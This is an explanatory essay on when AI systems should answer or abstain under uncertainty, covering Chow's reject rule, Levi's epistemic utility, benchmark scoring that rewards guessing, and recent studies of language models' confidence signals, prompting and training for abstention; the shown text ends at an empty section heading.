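Someone who asks a chatbot what year a film came out loses little if the answer is wrong. A pharmacist who asks for the highest safe dose of a drug could harm a patient by relying on a wrong answer. A system that is right 90% of the time may therefore be good enough for the first question and dangerous for the second. Under decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, a system should answer when an answer is worth more on average than silence. The standard of reliability therefore varies with what a correct answer, an error and silence would each mean for the person who asked.

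### When to answer

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, describes the best rule for a machine that classifies patterns, such as printed letters, and may reject a case instead of classifying it. In the simplest version, a correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L. The machine should answer when its probability of being correct is above the confidence threshold, t = L/(1 + L), and abstain when it is below. At the threshold, both choices have the same expected score.

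The rule also works for other values. If a correct answer, silence and a wrong answer are worth v_right, v_silent and v_wrong, the threshold is

t = (v_silent − v_wrong)/(v_right − v_wrong).

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applies the idea to programs that sort technical support requests. The penalty is 0 for a correct decision, 1 for a deferred ticket and 5 for a misrouted one. The threshold is (−1 + 5)/(0 + 5), or 80%, the same as for an error penalty of 4 in the simple version.

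Extreme values produce the same standards that other views defend for other reasons. If errors carry no penalty, the threshold is 0 and the system should always answer, as System A does. As L grows, the threshold approaches 100%, and in the limit the system should give only answers that are certain to be true. If silence is as bad as an error, as it was for the ambulance crew when both wrong turns were equally bad, the threshold is again 0 and the system should give its best guess, however weak.

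### Silence as the score to beat

In the invented example, System A gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong, B never answers, and D answers only the 50 easy questions and gets five wrong. Their scores depend on the penalty:

| Error penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 0 | 30 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | 0 | 0 |

B scores 0 at every penalty, so a system must score above 0 to justify answering. Its score is above 0 exactly when the share of its answers that are correct is above t. A is therefore worth using only at penalties below 1.5, and D only at penalties below 9.

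Even when the penalty for errors is mild, real models can score lower than a system that always answers "I don't know", which would score 0. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, OpenAI's SimpleQA results would give gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini, which answered more often, −51.

A system that follows Chow's rule can also end up never answering. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, seven setups using a prompted language model deferred every ticket under the fixed 80% threshold. The rule kept these models from misrouting tickets on the basis of weak confidence signals, but it didn't make them any better at sorting. Four classifiers trained for the task, with thresholds chosen on separate data, answered some tickets themselves and reduced the total cost.

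The baseline is 0 only because the scoring doesn't penalize silence. Suppose each unanswered question loses half a point, perhaps because the user has to pay an expert. With an error penalty of 1, B scores −50 and D scores 15, while A still scores 20 and comes out ahead. The threshold for answering drops to 25%, so D should now give its guesses on the hard questions too, since 30% of them are right.

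### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule requires p, the actual probability that the answer is correct, but a system has only an estimate of it. If a fault swapped D's labels and the penalty were 3, the rule would release the 50 hard answers instead of the easy ones. D would then score −90, worse than the −60 A scores by answering everything.

*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) therefore calibrates its estimates before applying the rule. It concerns programs that answer clinical questions by writing database queries in several steps. Each step uses computing time, so the program can also stop partway if it looks likely to fail. Stopping saves time without changing the score if the rule would have withheld the finished answer anyway. But if the rule would have released the answer, stopping may lose a correct answer or prevent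 an error.

One threshold may not be enough when calibration is uneven. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. For example, a system that is overconfident about dates but not places could use a higher threshold for dates.

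### Gambling with truth

In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), the philosopher Isaac Levi applied similar reasoning to belief. James had distinguished gaining truth from avoiding error, and Levi gave a way to calculate how to balance the risk of error against the value of information. A claim that rules out more possibilities is more informative but also more likely to be false. *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) describes his approach as decision-theoretic, with truth and information as its basic cognitive values.

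In one common formulation, an inquirer should accept the claim with the highest value of

α × (probability that the claim is true) + (1 − α) × (information in the claim).

The weight α reflects how much the inquirer cares about avoiding error. It must be at least 1/2, or an informative false claim could be worth more than a less informative true one. In the simplest case, the information in a claim is the share of possible answers it rules out.

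Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the capital of Australia is Canberra, a 20% chance that it is Sydney, 8% Melbourne and 2% Perth. The claim "Canberra" rules out three of the four cities, so its information is 0.75. The claim "Canberra or Sydney" is 90% likely to be true, but it rules out only two cities, so its information is 0.5. The table gives the value of each claim for three levels of caution.

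| Weight on truth (α) | Canberra | Canberra or Sydney | Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.615 | 0.500 |
| 2/3 | 0.717 | 0.767 | 0.737 | 0.667 |
| 0.95 | 0.703 | 0.880 | 0.944 | 0.950 |

The boldest inquirer accepts "Canberra", a more cautious one accepts "Canberra or Sydney", and the most cautious suspends judgement among all four cities. All three have the same evidence and assign the same probabilities. Chow's simplest case allows only a full answer or none, while Levi's inquirer can also accept a partial answer.

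The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* discusses a version closer to Chow's, in which a true belief is worth R, a false one −W and suspended judgement 0. By the general formula for t, believing a claim is better on average than suspending judgement if the claim's probability is above W/(R + W). This threshold is above 50% if W exceeds R, meaning that a false belief is worse than a true one is good. It is then always better to suspend judgement on two incompatible claims, such as that the capital is Canberra and that it is Sydney, than to believe both. At most one is true, so believing both scores at most R − W, which is below the 0 for suspending judgement on both.

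Levi's inquirer wants to know something and may have no practical use for it. A pharmacist cares about error because of its effects on patients. The two may set different thresholds for the same question, but neither can set one from the probabilities alone.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare language models, in effect set L to 0, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove this for any test that marks every response 1 or 0 and gives abstentions 0. There are finitely many plausible responses, and every possible answer key marks at least one of them correct that isn't an abstention. So whatever the test-taker believes about the key, some response has a probability above 0 of being correct.

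The argument doesn't depend on how a model works. A model that can search the web faces the same incentive whenever its search fails. In the article that accompanies the paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a model that guesses birthdays with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, it would score about ten points more than a model that admitted ignorance, and make about 3,640 errors.

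Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 to find out how common this scoring is. Eight came from two public leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The others were SWE-bench, in which models repair real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

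The exception, WildBench, uses another language model to rate responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. A response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with issues such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. Humanity's Last Exam mainly measures accuracy, though it also reports calibration error, which was above 70% for most models.

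Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and abstaining matters more in some than in others. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing a summary without commas, where models seldom fail for lack of knowledge. Some tests outside the ten do reward abstention. One question in a bias test from HELM's wider collection asks whether a Christian or a Muslim, both seen running from a bombing, probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But that test appears on a separate safety leaderboard, and Kalai and colleagues think a few such tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

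Their account explains why a developer who wants high scores would build a model that guesses. Developers also train models for other goals, such as pleasing users, and the survey doesn't measure how much of a given model's guessing comes from the incentive to score well.

### Putting the penalty in the question

School examinations have long faced the same problem. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. Under that rule, answering raised the expected score only if the chance of being right was above a threshold of 20%. A blind guess had exactly that chance, so it gained nothing on average. NEET, India's entrance examination for medical schools, gives 4 marks for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one. The threshold is again 20%, but the questions have four options, so a blind guess gains a quarter of a mark on average,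 and the penalty is too small to discourage it.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a similar rule to the benchmarks that developers already use. Each question would include the instruction "Answer only if you are > t confident" and state the penalty for an error, t/(1 − t). The preprint misprints the penalty for a threshold of 75% as 2. The formula gives 3, whereas a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile above about 67%. Their 2026 paper in *Nature* calls scoring rules that are stated in the question "open rubrics".

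If the penalty for errors is hidden, developers have no common target and must guess how cautious to make their models. A outscores D at a penalty of 0.2, but D outscores A at a penalty of 1. If the question states the penalty, D can release all its guesses at 0.2 and only the easy ones at 1, so it ties with A at 0.2 and beats it at 1. A single model can then be the best at every penalty, provided it adjusts its behaviour to the stated one. Models do this only loosely in several tests cited in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026).

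The *Nature* paper also includes a case study in which Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, each with and without a consistency check. SimpleQA suits the purpose because it grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, as *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) explains. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a system that always abstained would have scored higher.

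A score below zero means that the share of the model's given answers that were correct fell below the threshold, which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The models may still have known a great deal, but they answered too many questions on which they were likely to be wrong.

A consistency check compares a model's repeated answers to the same question and withholds them if they disagree. It can catch invented answers because they often vary, as when a model gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. The check's appeal depends on how answers are scored. Suppose it withholds 40 of System A's answers, 8 right and 32 wrong, leaving 52 right and 8 wrong.

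| Error penalty (L) | A without the check | A with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 52 |
| 3 | −60 | 28 |
| 9 | −300 | −20 |

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a check that only withholds answers can never raise the score, so a developer who wants to lead an accuracy ranking has no reason to use one. If wrong answers carry a penalty of 3, the same check turns a harmful system into a useful one. If the penalty is 9, the system should still stay silent, because only 87% of its remaining answers are right. Such a check also misses any error the model repeats every time.

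The case study covers models from 2025 and one kind of question, so it doesn't show that today's chatbots are generally worse than silence. SimpleQA's makers chose questions that the models of 2024 found difficult, and people also ask chatbots many easy ones. According to Kalai and colleagues, some models reach nearly 100% accuracy on SimpleQA, and such a model would score higher than silence under both penalties.

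### Who decides how bad an error is

Someone has to choose the threshold in an open rubric. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm from an error, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They argue that a test can still be objective if its thresholds are somewhat arbitrary or random, as long as the instructions state them.

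Random thresholds have an unexpected connection with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. Suppose an examiner picks t at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. To keep very high thresholds from dominating the total, a right answer earns 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t. The penalty is still t/(1 − t) times the reward, so Chow's threshold is unchanged. A system with confidence c answers whenever t is below c. If a is 1 when its guess is right and 0 when it is wrong, its average score on the question is

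∫ (a − t) dt from 0 to c = ac − c²/2 = ½[a − (c − a)²].

Over many questions, the average is half the difference between the accuracy of the system's guesses and its Brier score. A, which treats every guess as certain, scores 0.10, while C scores 0.18 and D 0.225. A system that gave every guess 0% confidence would never answer and would score 0, like B. For systems that make the same guesses, a test with random thresholds therefore produces the same ranking as the Brier score, without requiring them to state a percentage.

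This answers the objection for a general test of whether a system uses its confidence well, but weighting all thresholds equally is still a choice. A test for pharmacists' assistants should put more weight on thresholds near 100%. A company that releases a chatbot can't pick its thresholds at random, because its errors harm real users.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953) that such choices involve values. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people rightly demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. If an error about the drug is 99 times as bad as a correct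 verdict is good, Chow's rule requires 99% confidence. If an error about the buckles is only 4 times as bad, the rule requires 80%.

A developer who sets a chatbot's threshold makes the same kind of judgement. The developer might avoid it by releasing every guess with its probability and letting users apply their own thresholds. Rudner considers a similar proposal, that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is. He replies that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about that probability, which again requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough.

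The reply is correct, but it matters less for some users than for others. Suppose D labels an answer 90% when the true figure is 88%. Someone with a threshold of 50% would make the same choice with either figure, and the error affects only users with thresholds between 88% and 90%. The developer still has to judge how accurate the labels need to be, but the larger judgement, which threshold to use, is left to the person who will face the consequences.

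### Graver errors and partial answers

A single penalty treats all errors alike. For example, a chatbot's answer about a dog's medicine might have a 95% chance of being right, a 4% chance of being slightly wrong and a 1% chance of giving ten times the safe dose. If the slight error costs 1 point and the overdose costs 200, the answer's average value is

0.95 − 0.04 − 2.00 = −1.09.

The chatbot should therefore abstain. If every possible error lost it 1 point, an answer with the same 95% chance of being right would be worth 0.90 points. The chance of being right isn't enough to determine whether the chatbot should answer, but decision theory can still handle these cases. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes Chow's general rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. This is hard in practice because the system must estimate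 how likely each kind of error is and how much harm it would do.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't distinguish errors of different sizes. They also count a long response as an error if it contains even one falsehood, though they suggest that considering degrees of hallucination would be natural for a biography. Suppose a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is about 67%, so a threshold of 75% would rule out the whole biography even though each claim would easily pass on its own. A sensible writer would leave out the most doubtful claims and keep the rest.

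The categories of correct, wrong and abstained leave out that solution, along with hedged answers, requests for clarification and claims such as "Canberra or Sydney", which Levi's cautious inquirer prefers. Kalai and colleagues call their own scheme a "false trichotomy" but defend it as better than a false dichotomy because it lets models say "I don't know". They regard it as a practical change to existing tests, though the ideal might be to score a model by its value in actual use.

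That is a reasonable defence of a first step, and more categories don't always give better incentives. WildBench has ten grades, yet may rank an admission of ignorance below an answer with hallucinations. Each grade has to reflect what the response is worth to the user.

Even one extra category, such as unanswerable questions, can change when a system should answer. In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, abstaining earns 1 point if the database can't answer the question and 0 if it can. Suppose that the error penalty is 1, and that a program estimates a 60% chance that its answer is right and a 30% chance that the question has no answer. Under the simple version of Chow's rule, the threshold is 50%, so the program should answer, which earns 0.2 points on average. Abstaining would earn 0.3.

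## Whether language models can tell when to answer

System D can follow Chow's rule because the example assumes that the confidence it reports, 90% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, is accurate. A real language model can do the same only if it has an internal signal that distinguishes answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong, and that signal affects whether it answers. Otherwise, abstaining more often reduces the number of answers without making the remaining ones more likely to be right.

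### A signal that separates right answers from wrong ones

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced two measures of a model's confidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also uses them. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is an estimate of the probability that the model knows the answer, made before it proposes one. Researchers must rescale both numbers against questions with known answers before treating them as probabilities of being correct.

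The rescaling can make a large difference. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, the P(True) scores of Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA had a Brier score of 0.314. A constant confidence of 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. Rescaling lowered the Brier score to 0.189 without changing how the answers ranked. The ranking was already informative, since a randomly chosen right answer had a higher P(True) score than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

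*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use this kind of signal when they abstain. The researchers turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test and gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the same 1,000 questions twice. The first time, the model had to choose one of four options, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice. The second time, it could also abstain by choosing "5". The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

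GPT-4o's rescaled confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones about 90% of the time. It also predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold. The shift from abstaining to answering was gradual, and the fitted curve implies that GPT-4o would still abstain about 27% of the time at 97% confidence and answer about 27% of the time at 57%.

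GPT-4o made poor use of this good signal, as the results for the 1,000 questions show.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 637 | 363 | 0 |
| Option to abstain | 300 | 134 | 566 |

When GPT-4o could abstain, accuracy among the answers it gave rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If its preferred options had not changed between rounds, about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been right. If it had instead given its 434 most confident answers from the first round, about 94% would have been correct, assuming the confidence scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. Part of the gap between 69.1% and 94% may come from changed answers, because GPT-4o preferred a different option in the second round on 18% of the questions. With an error penalty of 3, the option to abstain raised its score from −45 to −10 per 100 questions, still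 below the 0 it would have scored by answering none.

Kumaran and colleagues found similar patterns in three other models. They left out a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so their findings apply to models that abstain fairly readily when given the option.

To test whether confidence affects abstention or only correlates with it, the researchers had to alter a model's internal activity, so they switched to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with confidence and 25 without, and calculated the average difference in its activity between the two sets. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions reduced abstention to 7.0%, while subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

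The experiment shows that this activity affects abstention, but less clearly that it represents confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the difference they calculated may partly be a direct preference for or against option 5. The activity was also a weak guide to which answers were wrong. Between the two extremes, coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy among the answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, which implies that the extra answers were right about half the time.

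### How the decision forms inside a model

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues traced a model's decision to answer or abstain to particular parts of its network. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using both answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, and others come with a text that omits the necessary facts.

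A language model scores every word or word fragment that could come next. Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores of openings that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", with the scores of all other openings:

Δ = (highest score for an answer) − (highest score for an abstention).

A positive Δ means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases. On average, Δ was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one 81% of the time, so it did distinguish between the two kinds of question. But the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

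Each part of the network adds its output to a running total, so the researchers could split Δ into contributions from each part. They put an adjustable gate on each part and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate and, in a separate run, to close every gate. They classified a part as supporting answering if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and as supporting abstaining if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. In the median model, only about 5% of the parts met either criterion.

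The parts that support answering are concentrated in earlier layers. Even when a model abstained, the total usually moved towards an answer through the first 80% of the network. The parts that support abstaining acted mainly after that and were often too weak to reverse the total.

Strengthening them has much the same effect as raising a threshold, and it isn't enough to solve the problem. When the researchers amplified them by up to three times, the models answered fewer of the unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but also declined more of the answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%).

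A small classifier that took the contributions as separate inputs was right about whether to answer on 81.4% of questions, compared with about 69% for the sign of Δ, and it reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar classifier that used the same number of other parts did no better than Δ. The models therefore contained useful information that was missing from their final scores.

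This evidence concerns questions that nobody could answer from the information available. The date of a battle is answerable, but a model that has learned the wrong date may have no internal sign that it is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues exclude such errors, so their circuit doesn't explain the mistakes on SimpleQA.

### When the penalty for an error rises

A system that follows Chow's rule should abstain more often as the error penalty rises. Its confidence should stay the same, because higher stakes don't change the evidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested both predictions in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026). They told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged up to 100 points, and asked them to answer or abstain and to state their confidence. Under Chow's rule, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty is 10 points,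 and at least 99% confident when it is 100.

The models' stated confidence stayed nearly constant, as it should, but so did their rate of abstention. They kept answering almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they got most answers wrong. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, releasing an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above the threshold. The table gives results on Humanity's Last Exam for four of the ten models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers adjusted the scores for the size of the penalty, and abstaining scores 0.

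| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The outside rule improved every model's score, but all ten still scored lower than they would have by never answering. The paper emphasises that models fail to act on what they "know". That fits GPT-5-nano, which avoided nearly all its losses once the rule withheld most of its answers. It doesn't fully explain the result for Qwen3-Next, which was usually wrong even though its stated confidence averaged 94%. For all ten models, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on this test was at least 47 percentage points, so acting on their stated confidence can't produce good decisions.

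A high rate of abstention can also be misleading. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tests 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. Each prompt tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average to 91%.

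The models were not following the rule, although the second figure alone might suggest that they were. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line in place and by 5.5 points without it. On average, models declined to answer 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. No consistent estimate of a model's chance of being right would justify both decisions.

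The models might have failed because they had no usable estimate of the chance that their answer was correct, so the study also supplied one. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated that it had, for example, a 70% chance of being correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The model should give this answer if the threshold is 50% and withhold it if the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt posed the same decision without including a question or an answer. Some models also relied on their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability, which makes the low score harder to interpret, but the score still suggests that a lack of accurate confidence isn't the only problem.

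Larger models respond to confidence thresholds, though not very precisely. In Kumaran and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, but it abstained on 47% of questions even when it needed only 10% confidence to answer. Each question had four options, so a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right and abstaining never made sense at that threshold. The four models in the *Nature* case study also became more cautious at higher thresholds, but they scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question.

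These responses seem to conflict with the flat rates that Wang and colleagues found. One possible reason is that a threshold specifies how confident a model needs to be, while the model has to work this out from a penalty. Wording also matters. The threshold instruction that affected GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that made Gemma abstain on every question when the threshold was 100%.

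### What a better prompt can do

If wording has such a strong effect, a well-designed prompt might make abstention more selective without further training. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a prompt designed to do this. It contains a request that the model state its confidence, five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence," and a scoring rule under which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the answer is more than 70% likely to be right.

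Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess anyway. They could then count how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

On PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects, GPT-5 mini with a plain prompt answered 97% of questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56% and got 36% of those answers wrong. It withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. A simple instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure lowered the error rate further, to 22%, but withheld more than half of the right answers. With the same instruction, the small model Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

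A tougher test is to compare I-CALM with simple ranking, which releases the same number of answers as I-CALM, starting with those in which the model states the most confidence. Zong and colleagues measure selectivity by subtracting the share of right answers withheld from the share of wrong answers withheld. A perfect selector scores 1, and one that withholds answers at random scores about 0. I-CALM scored higher than simple ranking on Llama 3 8B (0.49 versus 0.28) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.38 versus 0.33), but slightly lower on GPT-5 mini (0.44 versus 0.48).

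The paper reports an average improvement of 28.7%, but most of this comes from one small model, Llama, which improved by about 78%. Gemini improved by about 16%, and GPT-5 mini got worse by about 8%. The list of principles seems to help more widely. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and test, the full prompt was more selective than versions that left out the principles or the reward for abstaining.

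The prompt doesn't make a model calculate with the payoffs. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, and GPT-5 mini withheld 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 48% before. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40, it withheld 78%. With that reward, a model would score highest by always abstaining, because a correct answer earns only 1 point, but GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of its correct answers. It seems to have treated the payoffs as a sign of how welcome an abstention would be.

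### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also build the payoffs into training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* describes and tests TruthRL, a method by Wei and colleagues that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. With this error penalty of 1, the model should in theory learn to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

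If a model learned this rule, changing the reward for abstaining would change how often it answered. A reward of 0.5 raises the threshold to 75%, and a reward of −0.5 lowers it to 25%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* trained separate copies of three models (7 or 8 billion parameters) under each reward and tested them on three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and test, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answered 72.7% of TriviaQA questions when the threshold was 75% and 73.9% when it was 25%. In the ninth, the share moved in the wrong direction, with Llama 3.1 8B answering 45.5% of PopQA questions under the strictest threshold and 38.2% under the most lenient.

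The paper cites other researchers who also saw trained models collapse into a narrow, cautious range of answer rates. One of these studies, by Che and colleagues, traces the collapse to a training signal that disappears. This can happen because the method compares sampled responses to the same question. If every response is an abstention, all of them earn the same reward, and training doesn't favour any of them. If every response is an answer, the reward for abstaining is never given. The model can therefore learn when to abstain from this reward only on questions that it sometimes answers and sometimes doesn't.

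The collapse isn't inevitable, since Arora and colleagues trained a model to follow five levels of caution on mathematical problems. But learned caution can be fragile. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also trained OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to follow stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which it hadn't seen in training, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 50%. At 75%, it answered only 1%, but adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 90%. With four training thresholds instead of two, the model answered less often as the threshold rose, but the same sentence still made it answer nearly everything.

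### Better answers or better abstention

TruthRL's rewards can improve a model's answers as well as its abstention, and *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* separates the two effects. At coverage c, the selective risk is

r = r₀/c − G − ((1 − c)/c) × H.

Here r₀ is the share of questions the original model gets wrong when it answers all of them. Answering ability, G, is the number of those errors that training corrects minus the number it introduces, divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability, H, is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong. System D gives the same guesses as A, so its G is 0. Its r₀ is 40% and its coverage is 50%. Of its 50 abstentions, 35 prevent an error, so its H is 70%. Its risk is therefore 0.8 − 0 − 0.7, or 10%.

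Distinguishing ability averaged 84.3% in models trained with TruthRL. The paper compared this with selectors that withheld some of the original models' answers without changing the models. A selector that used only the probabilities of the words in an answer reached 59.5%. A stronger one, which sampled several answers and checked whether they agreed in meaning, reached 84.6%. TruthRL's advantage over the stronger selector therefore came entirely from better answers, with an average answering ability of 5.1 percentage points.

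The paper then tests training the models only to answer correctly and leaving abstention to a separate classifier, which uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right. The table compares this approach's average selective risk with that of three methods that train a model to abstain. All comparisons within a row use the same coverage.

| Method that trains the model to abstain | Its risk | Risk with the original model and a classifier | Risk with an accuracy-trained model and a classifier |
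|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The separate approach lowered risk by 1.5 percentage points compared with TruthRL, 8.1 compared with R-Tuning and 9.4 compared with UCPO. It also lets an operator change the coverage without training a new model. The advantage over TruthRL is less secure than the other two because it came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, where it was about 5 points. TruthRL was slightly better on average across the other two models.

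Training for accuracy can also damage a model's own confidence signals. In Llama 3.1 8B, several signals became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The classifier largely avoided this loss because the researchers refitted it after the training. An operator who updates a model would also have to refit the classifier, using a new set of answers marked right or wrong. Even in the best results in the table, more than a fifth of the answers are wrong.

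### When the questions change

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also compares training a model with training a separate selector. Four versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B gave results that varied too much between training runs to show a consistent benefit. The selector, trained on 8,000 of the model's answers to TriviaQA questions, each marked right or wrong, gave clearer gains. Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, coverage on new TriviaQA questions rose from 20.2% with the rescaled P(True) score to 30.9% with the selector. Selective risk, calculated from the pooled answers at both thresholds, fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

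The average combines two different improvements. At the 65% threshold, coverage stayed at about 40%, while risk fell from 23.0% to 16.2%. At the 85% threshold, the P(True) filter released answers to only two of the 2,000 questions. The selector released answers to about 21% of the questions, and 11.3% of those answers were wrong.

The study then used the same selector, without adjustment, on 500 questions from another set, NQ-Open. A correct answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong one lost t, and declining to answer scored 0. The selector averaged −0.012 points per question, which was better than the P(True) filter's −0.031 but worse than never answering.

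The selector still ranked these answers fairly well, placing a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 65% for P(True). But its probabilities were too high for the new questions because the study had calibrated them on TriviaQA. At the 85% threshold, about 34% of the released answers were wrong, whereas a calibrated selector would have kept errors below 15%.

The shortfall may be partly due to strict marking. The automatic grader accepted only listed wordings, and a human reviewer checked 150 responses from both sets and found 40 correct ones that the grader had marked wrong. With the reviewer's corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, which is too close to 0 to distinguish from never answering. The advantage on TriviaQA barely changed. The corrections cover only a small part of the results.

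Smaller models had a similar problem. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* applied an outside threshold to rescaled P(True) scores. A scale fitted on TriviaQA and used on PopQA made the systems do worse, at a threshold of 75%, than if they had never answered. A scale fitted on PopQA and used on TriviaQA made them too cautious. A chatbot's operator faces the same risk whenever the mix of users' questions changes.

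### A public ranking in which silence scores zero

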